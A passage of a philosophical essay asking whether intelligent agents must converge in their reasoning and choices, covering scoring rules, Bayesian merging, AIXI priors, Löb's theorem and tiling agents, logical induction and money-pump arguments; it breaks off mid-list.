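David Lewis points out in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) that an agent trying to choose the most accurate inductive method already needs a method to estimate accuracy. He compares the agent to a shopper who wants to know which consumer magazine to trust and finds that each one ranks consumer magazines.

Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thinks a reasonable method must be immodest. If a method rates a rival as more accurate, anyone who trusts the method ought to switch to the rival, so trust in the original method cannot be stable. Immodesty is a kind of reflective stability for methods of forming beliefs. But Lewis doesn't think immodesty is enough. He borrows an example of a fortune-teller who checked whether crystal-gazing was reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she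 saw the answer "Yes".

How much immodesty helps depends on how many methods have it. Lewis applied it to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. To predict the colour of the next ball, these methods add λ imaginary balls to the sample, divided equally among the possible colours, and use each colour's frequency in the enlarged sample as its probability. A larger λ makes the method more cautious. If there are two colours and eight of ten balls so far were red, λ = 0 gives red a probability of 0.8, λ = 2 gives 9/12 or 0.75, and λ = 10 gives 13/20 or 0.65.

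Lewis calculated that exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any given evidence. If he had been right, immodesty alone would have determined a single way to learn, which would have strongly supported the convergence thesis. But the immodest method was sometimes λ = 0, which becomes certain that the next ball is red after seeing one red ball. Lewis thought this absurd and suspected the measure of accuracy. The mistake was in the calculation, which counted how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence had already ruled out. When those circumstances are excluded, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence, so immodesty cannot be used to choose among them.

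The mathematics of scoring forecasts makes it easier to see why. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability x for rain and pays a penalty equal to the square of the error: (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. If her own credence (her degree of belief) is p, she expects to pay

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on x, and the first is smallest when x = p, so she expects the lowest penalty when she reports her own credence. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

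A rival whose credence is 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.16 for his own report and 0.41 for her report of 0.7. She expects 0.21 for her own and 0.46 for his. Each expects their own forecast to do better, and the same holds for every coherent credence between 0 and 1, so neither has a reason to change their credence. This result depends on how they measure error. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome rather than its square, she would minimize her expected penalty by reporting 1, which lowers it from 0.42 to 0.30. Plain distance would lead nearly every forecaster to report 0 or 1, which is a good reason not to use it.

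Scoring credences by squared error still rules some out. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, which add up to more than 1. Her total penalty is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have lowered it to 0.32 or 0.72. For every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them has a smaller squared error whatever happens. An agent that cares about accuracy in this sense therefore has a reason to obey those laws, whatever credences it starts with. (The parallel arguments about coherent preferences concern losing money or other goods, not being wrong.) But the laws of probability allow a fortune-teller to be as confident in her crystal ball as a meteorologist is in a barometer.

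### Principles that fail their own test

Checking whether a principle supports itself may not identify the right one, but it can exclude some wrong ones. Adam Elga's *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) argues that conciliationism is incoherent because it can undermine itself. Suppose Ann is 0.9 confident in conciliationism and meets Bob, whom she considers her equal and who is only 0.1 confident in it. Conciliationism requires her to move to about 0.5, and more opponents like Bob would take her lower. She then no longer has much reason to follow conciliationism.

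Philosophers have argued ever since about whether Elga may exempt the topic of disagreement itself from the rule. Pittard defends a similar exemption, arguing that the reason for conciliating is a concern to defer to other people's judgement, and that this reason applies only to ordinary disagreements. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that neither defence succeeds. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, goes further and argues that conciliationism undermines itself permanently, even if philosophers later change their minds. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that many other views about disagreement have the same problem to some degree.

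Ann gets into difficulty only because she has met Bob. A conciliationist who lived alone or among other conciliationists would find nothing wrong with the rule by its own standard. Two equally intelligent agents could therefore differ about the rule because they had met different people, at least until they met each other. The objection shows that people who meet enough able opponents of the rule can't follow it and go on believing it, but it doesn't show that the rule is false.

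Cosmology provides another case. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious observer, complete with false memories, that random motion assembles from scattered matter and that lasts only a moment. One is extremely unlikely to form in any given period. But in a universe that keeps fluctuating for long enough after its stars burn out, Boltzmann brains would greatly outnumber the observers who evolved on planets. Someone who accepts a theory that predicts such a universe seems forced to conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain. *Realism about the external world* (2026) sets out the argument that her memories would then probably be false, including everything she remembers about the physics that led her to the theory.

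Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls such theories cognitively unstable, meaning that they cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He doesn't claim that the data rule these theories out. The brains that worry him are locally identical to ordinary observers, so nothing in their experience would reveal what they are.

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Don Page (2017) finds it disturbing to invoke a special principle of cognitive instability when ordinary probability is enough. A Bayesian asks how probable each theory makes his own observation. Most brains that formed by accident would presumably have jumbled experiences, so a theory on which such brains predominate makes an orderly experience, such as reading a page of physics, very improbable. If one theory gives that experience a probability of one half and its rival one in a million, a reader who started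 with even odds should favour the first by 500,000 to 1.

Page's answer requires partly subjective prior probabilities and numbers that he admits are very hard to calculate, while Carroll's requires neither. If Carroll is right, any agent that supports its beliefs by evidence and memory has a reason not to believe that it is probably a momentary brain, whatever its goals or prior probabilities. But these agents would agree only in withholding belief from one group of theories, and the remaining theories are as diverse as before.

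### Methods that inquiry cannot do without

David Enoch and Joshua Schechter try to explain why we may trust our most basic methods of reasoning without relying on those methods to support themselves. Their main example is inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever would best explain the facts. This method is hard to defend without using it, yet nobody thinks we could just as well adopt Inference to the Third Worst Explanation, a rule Enoch and Schechter invent for contrast.

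Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008), hold that reason requires thinkers to engage in certain projects, probably including making sense of the world, deliberating about what to do, planning, and evaluating their own thinking. They argue that a thinker has at least provisional justification for using a basic method if she could succeed in such a project by using it and could not succeed if the method were ineffective. They adapt a parable from Hans Reichenbach in which a blind man, lost in the mountains, feels his way along a path with a stick. He has no evidence that the path leads to safety, but it is his only chance of getting out, so he would be foolish not to follow it.

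This excludes inferring the third-worst explanation and, presumably, consulting a crystal ball, since inquiry can go on even if those methods don't work. It also gives different agents some reason to share methods, because even a paperclip maximiser would be bad at finding steel if it couldn't make sense of the world.

One might doubt the step from action to belief, since the blind man has a practical reason to follow the path but none to believe that it is safe. Enoch and Schechter reply that the question is whether a thinker is behaving responsibly, and that a responsible thinker may use a method when inquiry could not succeed if the method failed. Even if we accept this, the account doesn't single out one set of methods. They allow that a close relative of inference to the best explanation might serve as well, and they limit their claims to "beings like us". A mind with a different constitution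 might succeed with other methods. If every intelligent mind does need something like inference to the best explanation, it needs it in order to inquire, and an agent could stop inquiring without contradicting itself.

### Do shared rules produce shared beliefs?

Even if all intelligent agents obey the laws of probability, they might start with different priors. Bayes' rule, the usual rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. Whether agents who follow this rule end up agreeing therefore depends on how different their priors are and whether they see the same evidence.

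Suppose two agents, both unsure of a coin's bias, watch it land heads 80 times in 100 tosses. The first starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, which spreads probability evenly over all possible biases, and the second with a Beta(10,1) prior, which strongly favours heads. After h heads in n tosses, an agent with a Beta(a,b) prior predicts heads on the next toss with probability (a + h)/(a + b + n). Before any tosses, the first agent predicts heads at 0.50 and the second at about 0.91. After the hundred tosses they nearly agree, predicting 81/102 and 90/111, or about 0.79 and 0.81.

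The third agent is certain that the coin is fair and still gives heads a probability of 0.5, even though a fair coin would produce 80 or more heads in fewer than one in a billion such trials. Its arithmetic is correct. It gave every biased coin a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no run of heads can change its mind. If it had instead allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the coin had some unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, it would now give heads a probability of about 0.78.

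In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when two agents' forecasts merge. Suppose one agent's prior gives positive probability to every event that a second agent considers possible (the second prior is then "absolutely continuous" with respect to the first). QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if both agents watch the same data forever, the second should be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, both agents should be certain of this. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) puts the two-way condition more simply: the agents "agree on what events are possible". *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*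 (Parmigiani, 2012) calls such agents "not too opinionated".

Under the theorem, the agent that began nearly certain of a green sky and the one nearly certain of a blue sky would come to agree if they shared their other assumptions and trusted their sensors to be informative. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes a weaker kind of merging, which concerns only the near future and doesn't always need the Blackwell-Dubins condition. For example, if the coin were fair, the agent with the even prior would come to give heads a probability close to 0.5 on each toss, like the agent that was certain the coin was fair. But the two would never agree about whether the long-run frequency is exactly one half, because the agent with the even prior gives that a probability of zero, as it does any other exact figure.

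But the theorem puts no limit on how long convergence can take. Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" for things that are green if observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald anyone has observed so far is both green and grue. Suppose one agent thinks it a thousand times more likely that all emeralds are green than that all are grue, and another agent thinks the reverse. Until the date, both hypotheses fit each new emerald equally well, so the evidence doesn't change either agent's odds. The agents make different predictions about the first emerald observed after the date, and only that observation will change their odds. By then, someone could have defined a similar word with a later date, which would raise the same problem again. The second agent obeys the laws of probability and hasn't ignored any evidence, though most people think it is being silly.

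A natural response is to give every agent the same prior, one that favours simple hypotheses. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised learner that no real computer could run, uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could produce and more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in (technically, on the choice of universal Turing machine). A language with a short word for "grue" would make the grue hypothesis simple.

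A bad choice of language does limited damage to an agent that only observes, because every universal prior leaves all the computable possibilities open and the data can correct it. An agent that acts also affects which data it gets. Jan Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), construct universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. One makes the agent nearly certain that it will never receive reward again if it departs from some fixed way of behaving. As long as that behaviour brings in a little reward, the agent sticks to it and never sees what would have happened otherwise, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Two such agents with different priors could be in the same world, reason flawlessly and never agree, because they would not see the same data, which the Blackwell-Dubins theorem requires.

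The result also affects the meaning of "sufficiently intelligent". Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows explicitly that this measure depends on the choice of prior. According to Leike and Hutter, an AIXI agent built on one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another, and any computable policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum under some universal prior. Anyone who uses this measure to argue that only intelligent agents converge must therefore choose a prior before deciding which agents count as intelligent.

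Exploration helps an agent correct a mistaken prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sooner or later try something its prior had led it to avoid and discover that nothing terrible happened. But an AIXI agent that is nearly certain it would lose everything by experimenting will calculate that experiments aren't worth the risk. It would have to start with a habit of exploring, because its own reasoning would not lead it to acquire one.

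## Can an agent certify that its own reasoning is sound?

An agent that could rewrite its own code might add a habit of exploring and anything else it thought it lacked. It would first want to know that the new version would reason soundly. But it has to examine the new version with its present reasoning, and a fault in that reasoning could make the examination unreliable. If it writes a separate program to do the checking, it needs some assurance that the program is sound too. An agent that leaves its code alone still has this problem if it intends to think again tomorrow, because it relies on its future reasoning to be sound.

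Two theorems of mathematical logic show that ordinary consistent systems can't prove in advance that everything they will ever prove is true. With such a proof, an agent could approve any copy of itself, which might seem to end the regress.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. Suppose that T, like Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Numbers can encode texts, so statements in T can be about T's own proofs. Write □A for "A has a proof in T" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

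- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931): if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.
- Löb's theorem (1955): if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians would accept that if someone proves it, it is true. But by Löb's theorem, the formal system T can prove "if T proves the conjecture, then it is true" only if T can prove the conjecture itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which a contradiction, ⊥, replaces the conjecture. "If T proves ⊥, then ⊥ is true" is equivalent to "T does not prove ⊥", which means that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove ⊥.

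The proof of Löb's theorem uses a relative of the sentence in Curry's paradox, with provability in place of truth. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A, or "if L has a proof, then A". Now suppose that T proves □A → A. T can carry out the following argument:

1. If L has a proof, so does □L → A, because the two are provably equivalent.
2. If L has a proof, so does □L, because T can verify any proof that someone writes out.
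3. So if L has a proof, A has one too, by modus ponens. In symbols, □L → □A.
4. Since □A → A, it follows that □L → A.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L, and then step 4 gives A.

To endorse all its proofs in advance, T would have to prove □A → A (if T proves A, then A) for every statement A. It would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T can prove □A → A only for statements it can already prove, so the endorsement adds nothing.

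T's inability to prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥, is not evidence that T is unsound. A proof of ¬□⊥ in T would not have reassured anyone who doubted T, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

A stronger system, T₁, can prove that whatever T proves is true. It consists of T plus the statement □A → A for every A, where □ still refers to proofs in T. But T₁ can't prove the same about its own proofs. That requires a T₂, and so on. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but he used a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic, so a sceptic can question that induction instead.

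### Agents that act only on proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an agent that builds other agents. The agent has a goal G and takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b leads to G. It is considering a successor with the same goal and rule. An agent tiles if it approves of successors like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

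The parent can't check the successor's actions one by one. If it could work them all out beforehand, it would have little reason to build the successor. Chess programmers are in a similar position, since they can't predict their engine's moves but can still have good reasons to expect it to win. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in calling this the Vingean Principle: trust has to come from abstract reasoning about the successor, without a forecast of what it will do. So the parent reasons like this:

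- The successor will do b only if it has proved that b leads to G.
- Whatever the successor proves is true.
- So whatever the successor does will lead to G.

If the successor also uses T, the second line requires the parent to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if T already proves b → G for every b. A parent using such a system could prove that every action achieves its goal, so it would approve any action, however destructive. If T doesn't prove this, the parent can't approve an exact copy of itself. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle.

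The parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that T's theorems are true, so it can build a successor that uses T. But that successor could approve only a system weaker than T. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ reaches T after a hundred generations, and the next successor must then use a weaker system still. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is a problem for an agent that hopes to improve. This is called the descending chain of trust.

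A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* proposes an easier test. The parent would check only that the successor acts on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. No generation could then improve its logic, and the commenter asks whether this drawback is too severe. The test also shows only that the successor will be as careful as the parent. The parent still can't prove that the successor's actions will achieve G. An agent could adopt the test anyway, as people do when they hand work to a colleague with the same training. Its trust in T would then be an unproven part of its rule of action.

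One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own repairs is an endless list of systems, in which each system endorses the next unless its own place in the list encodes a proof that standard set theory is inconsistent. Nobody expects to find such a proof, so in effect every system endorses its successor. However, all of these systems prove that set theory is inconsistent. An agent that used one would therefore have a belief that is almost certainly false, and if it also took as an axiom that set theory is consistent, its axioms would contradict one another.

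Benja Fallenstein devised another repair, which uses a single system with a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The system assumes that if κ is greater than 0, anything it proves about κ is also true of κ − 1. Parent and successor can use the same system, because neither specifies the number. But each use of this assumption lowers the number by one, and the system can't prove that κ is greater than 0 to begin with. The chain of trust is still finite, and the agent doesn't know how long it is.

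### Trust in probabilities

Both theorems concern proof, and an agent might settle for high probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a coherent agent can know its own probabilities almost exactly. Their principle is that, for any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

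In words, if the agent's probability for A lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

To see why "almost" is necessary, let A be the sentence "The agent gives A a probability below 0.5". If the agent gave A a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that this probability was between 0.2 and 0.4, so it would be certain that A was true and would have to give it a probability of 1. If it gave A 0.7, it would be certain that A was false and would have to give it 0. The only stable value is 0.5. The agent can be certain that its probability lies within any band around 0.5, however narrow, but not that it is exactly 0.5.

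So the agent can know itself to any desired precision, but an infinitely small margin of error remains. It also gives up computability. The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but gives no practical way to find one, and Demski and colleagues point out that the framework isn't computationally feasible.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, which a computer could in principle run, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes further. For example, if nobody has an efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to the claim that any particular one of them is a 7. The paper treats the probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient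 trading strategy can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

Such a reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. If it learns today that it will later give some theorem a probability above 0.7, it should give the theorem at least about 0.7 now. An exact version of this rule would fail for the sentence "My later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Learning that the later probability will be above 0.5 would show that the sentence is false, yet the rule would require giving it a probability of at least 0.5. *Logical Induction* avoids the paradox by blurring the threshold. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment for philosophers, describes this as access to future beliefs with limited precision.

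A logical inductor's trust in its own axioms is also limited. It becomes almost certain that no proof of up to a million symbols derives a contradiction from them, and the same holds if that limit grows at any computable rate as the inductor runs. But if the axioms are consistent, it never becomes certain of that, because it keeps some doubt about every statement they don't prove, and by Gödel's theorem they don't prove their own consistency.

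These guarantees apply only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues give poor bounds on how long that is. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Demski and colleagues add that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". An agent that has to decide soon about a successor would get little help from a theorem about what it will eventually believe.

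### Systems that prove their own consistency

Gödel's theorem applies to systems of ordinary strength, and the logician Dan Willard spent years studying weaker systems to which it doesn't apply. He explains in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) that each of his systems contains an axiom which in effect states that the system itself is consistent. The system can therefore prove its own consistency in one line. Adding such an axiom to a system of ordinary strength would produce a contradiction, but Willard found weaker systems in which it doesn't.

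To do so, Willard had to weaken multiplication. His systems can express the relation "x times y equals z" and confirm that 3 times 4 equals 12, but they don't assume that every pair of numbers has a product. Multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Adding a number to itself makes it one binary digit longer, whereas squaring it roughly doubles its length. Gödel's argument needs numbers large enough to encode long proofs about proofs, and a system without unrestricted multiplication can't guarantee that they exist. Willard reports in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) that two of his ways of avoiding the theorem fail if every pair of numbers has a product.

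The certificate also applies only to a particular method of proof, semantic tableaux, in which a statement counts as proved when every attempt to make it false fails. If the system also takes the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) as an explicit axiom, the axiom "I am consistent" changes its meaning, because "I" then refers to a different system. Willard's systems are weak in some respects, but he can arrange for them to prove more than Peano arithmetic does about which checkable properties all numbers have. But someone who wonders whether such a system is consistent has to consult Willard's proof, which is outside the system.

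### Recent work on tiling

In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with tiling research, one participant says they lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough. *Understanding Trust* attempts to provide such results. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The paper studies agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

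Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire plan at once and values plans only for the behaviour they lead to. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan leads to the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already decided everything has no later decisions to trust.

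Another of their theorems lets the agent decide as it goes along, without knowing its later choices. The theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only a single response, and that the agent values its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent does reason about its own decision procedure, but much of its trust in that procedure is built into the assumptions.

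Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, describes a later paper as an incremental improvement. The later paper allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the earlier theorems treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works. The unreviewed note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an attempt to replace the chess-move assumption with errors that shrink to zero on average as the agent learns. This approach still needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices affect one another or a requirement that the agent explore.

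Engineers who build self-modifying programs have mostly stopped waiting for proofs and rely on tests instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code while developers keep the versions that score best on programming tests. It finds that a version's score doesn't reliably predict how well that version can keep improving itself. A test score is easier to obtain than a proof, but it supports trust only in what the test measures.

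### Must every agent trust the same system?

Suppose one agent reasons in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and another in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is sound, as nearly everyone believes, both systems are consistent. The second is consistent because, if its added axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

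The two agents agree on every sum. If they search all proofs of up to a million symbols for one that ends in 0 = 1, both will find none. The second agent will then say that the contradiction must be in a longer proof. It is like someone who believes that emeralds are grue but never names the date. It is mistaken, but no finite search will prove it wrong, and it need never contradict itself.

The best reason to side with the first agent is probably that mathematicians have used Peano arithmetic for more than a century without meeting a contradiction, and have a clear picture of the numbers it describes. That isn't a deductive argument, and it is good evidence only for an agent that already has inductive habits and a suitable prior.

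Agents that have to build bridges or count paperclips will almost certainly agree about elementary calculation, because mistakes there are harmful and easy to detect. Beyond that, they could reasonably trust different things. One might use a strong system and accept that it can't prove itself sound, while another might adopt one of Willard's systems and give up the assumption that any two numbers have a product. Two logical inductors with the same axioms will eventually agree about everything the axioms prove or refute, but they may assign different probabilities to statements the axioms leave undecided.

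This also counts against step 3 of the regress argument. If stopping at an unproved assumption made an agent incoherent, every agent that relied on a consistent system of ordinary strength would be incoherent, including agents that had converged. On Wright's account of entitlement, such an agent could rely on its system without proof, whichever system it used.

MATS's *Abram Demski* describes Demski's current research on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI. The question would be much easier to answer if reasoning well were enough to make both inductors trust the same system.

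## Does avoiding sure losses force every agent to choose in the same way?

Agents that trust different systems of reasoning might still choose by the same rule. According to the usual argument that they will, an agent whose preferences lack a certain form can end up giving away something it values for nothing. That is bad by the agent's own standards, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would presumably correct its preferences. Unlike the regress argument, this one doesn't require agents to give reasons, so it applies even to a paperclip maximiser, which may not care about justification but does care about losing paperclips.

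### Intending an end without the means

A person is means-end incoherent if, for example, she intends to visit Venice, believes she has to buy a ticket to get there, and doesn't intend to buy one. Philosophers widely regard this as irrational, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

One answer is that the would-be tourist is failing to respond to a reason. Niko Kolodny objected that if people always have a reason to be rational, someone should be able to say what it is, and it isn't clear that anyone can. John Brunero agrees with Kolodny but still thinks that incoherence is a real failure. As Lee (2025) explains in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, Brunero holds that belief aims at truth and intention aims at controlling action, in the same sense that a liver's function is to filter blood. The tourist is bound to fail at one of these, because either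 she never gets to Venice and her intention fails, or she gets there without a ticket and her belief was false. According to Brunero, the pressure she feels when someone points this out comes from what an intention is, and if she felt none, she would only be hoping to see Venice.

Brunero supports this with cases in which incoherence benefits the agent. Professor Henri Liable plans to get his new course certified and knows that he must contact the administrators to do it, but he does not intend to contact them. The plan pleases his head of department, who is good at telling what people intend, and his inaction makes him less likely to be given more work of this kind. Lee answers that Henri is still open to criticism, because means-end reasoning is valid in much the same way as modus ponens. For example, if someone needs a ticket to go somewhere, their intention to go can't succeed unless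 their intention to buy a ticket does. Lee thinks that nobody can deflect criticism for breaking a valid rule by pointing to the benefits, and that the prospect of such criticism is itself a reason to comply.

Brunero's account is easier to extend to other minds, because it applies to anything that has beliefs and intentions. Lee also holds that the rules bind all rational beings, but he identifies them by their standing in "our social practice of justification", and an agent that takes no part in this practice may not care about being criticized for breaking them. On either account, the tourist can become coherent by buying the ticket, giving up on Venice, or ceasing to believe that she needs a ticket, so two agents in her position could both become coherent and end up in different cities.

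### The expected-utility axioms

Most choices involve risk, and the standard theory for these is expected-utility maximisation. The agent gives each possible outcome o a number u(o), its utility. The expected utility of an option X is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes X:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) u(o).

The agent picks the option with the highest sum. (Rival decision theories disagree about which probabilities belong in it.)

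Suppose a paperclip maximiser can have either 1,000 paperclips for certain or a 50% chance of 3,000 and otherwise none. If its utility equals the number of paperclips, the gamble has an expected utility of 1,500, so it takes the gamble. If its utility is the square root of that number, the certain option has a utility of about 31.6 and the gamble an expected utility of about 27.4, so it takes the certain option. The two choices differ, but both maximise expected utility.

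John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented in this way if and only if they satisfy four axioms. X, Y and Z are lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
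- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it gets Z otherwise in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

The theorem doesn't mention losses. Writers on AI safety have nevertheless cited it and several others as "coherence theorems" showing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose options that are worse by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the theorems they cite and finds that none shows this. Some concern sure losses from bets, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, as the results about scoring forecasts did. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's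 preferences are complete and transitive. Deriving the axioms from losses requires money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions.

### Going round in circles

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes how an ordinary person could have cyclic preferences. She can have coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two (B) or three (C). She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

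Suppose she has A and will pay $1 to swap her cup for any cup she prefers. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again and is $3 poorer, and she will lose another $3 each time she is offered the same three swaps.

If she knows that there will be exactly three offers, she can avoid this by reasoning backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 less. She would rather keep C, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She ends up with three lumps and $1 less, which she prefers to her starting position.

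Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. She has A again. The exploiter first offers to go away for $1. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading. She knows that she would accept C at the last offer, so refusing B would mean getting C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay would therefore mean getting B, and she prefers A to B, even with a dollar less. So she pays a dollar to keep a cup that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. In Gustafsson's version with more rounds, she pays over $1,000,000.

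She could resolve to refuse every offer. But at the last offer she would then have to keep A even though she still prefers C. Or she could insist that having A after turning down C is a different outcome from simply having A. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise no series of choices would ever be irrational. This rule is sensible for a theory of rationality, but it imposes a standard that doesn't come from the agent's own preferences. If an agent does care how it got its coffee, the exploiter may not have taken anything it values.

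There is a similar argument for Independence. Most people choose a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but choose a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with only a one-in-ten chance of getting to play, so this combination violates Independence. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* shows how someone with these preferences can lose money in a game with a switch and two ten-sided dice. The switch starts at the 10% chance of $1 million, and the player pays a cent to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. The first die determines whether she stays in the game. If she does, she now faces the first pair, and she pays another cent to move the switch back. Whatever the first die shows, she ends up with less money than if she had left the switch alone. Here too, a player who foresaw the second choice would not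 pay the first cent.

### When an agent can't rank its options

An agent that always chooses something when it has to can still violate Completeness, because having no preference between two options isn't always indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who can't rank these may still be unable to rank them when someone adds a dollar to the egg. She then has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which violates Completeness. Such tests reveal incompleteness only under certain conditions, which *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives exactly. The paper concludes that the tests need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

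Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The owner of the egg can't rank B against either A or A−, so she might swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves her with the egg and a dollar less. But she could have refused either swap without acting against any preference, whereas the coffee drinker preferred each swap she made.

Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she refuses A− and keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never requires her to act against those preferences. Suppose she turned down A for a choice between B and C, and the policy now forbids B because she prefers A to B. This would conflict with her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then she would also prefer A to C, so she would like both remaining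 options less than A and, with foresight, would never have turned A down.

Gustafsson tries to construct a money pump that compels her to pay. A dealer makes her up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
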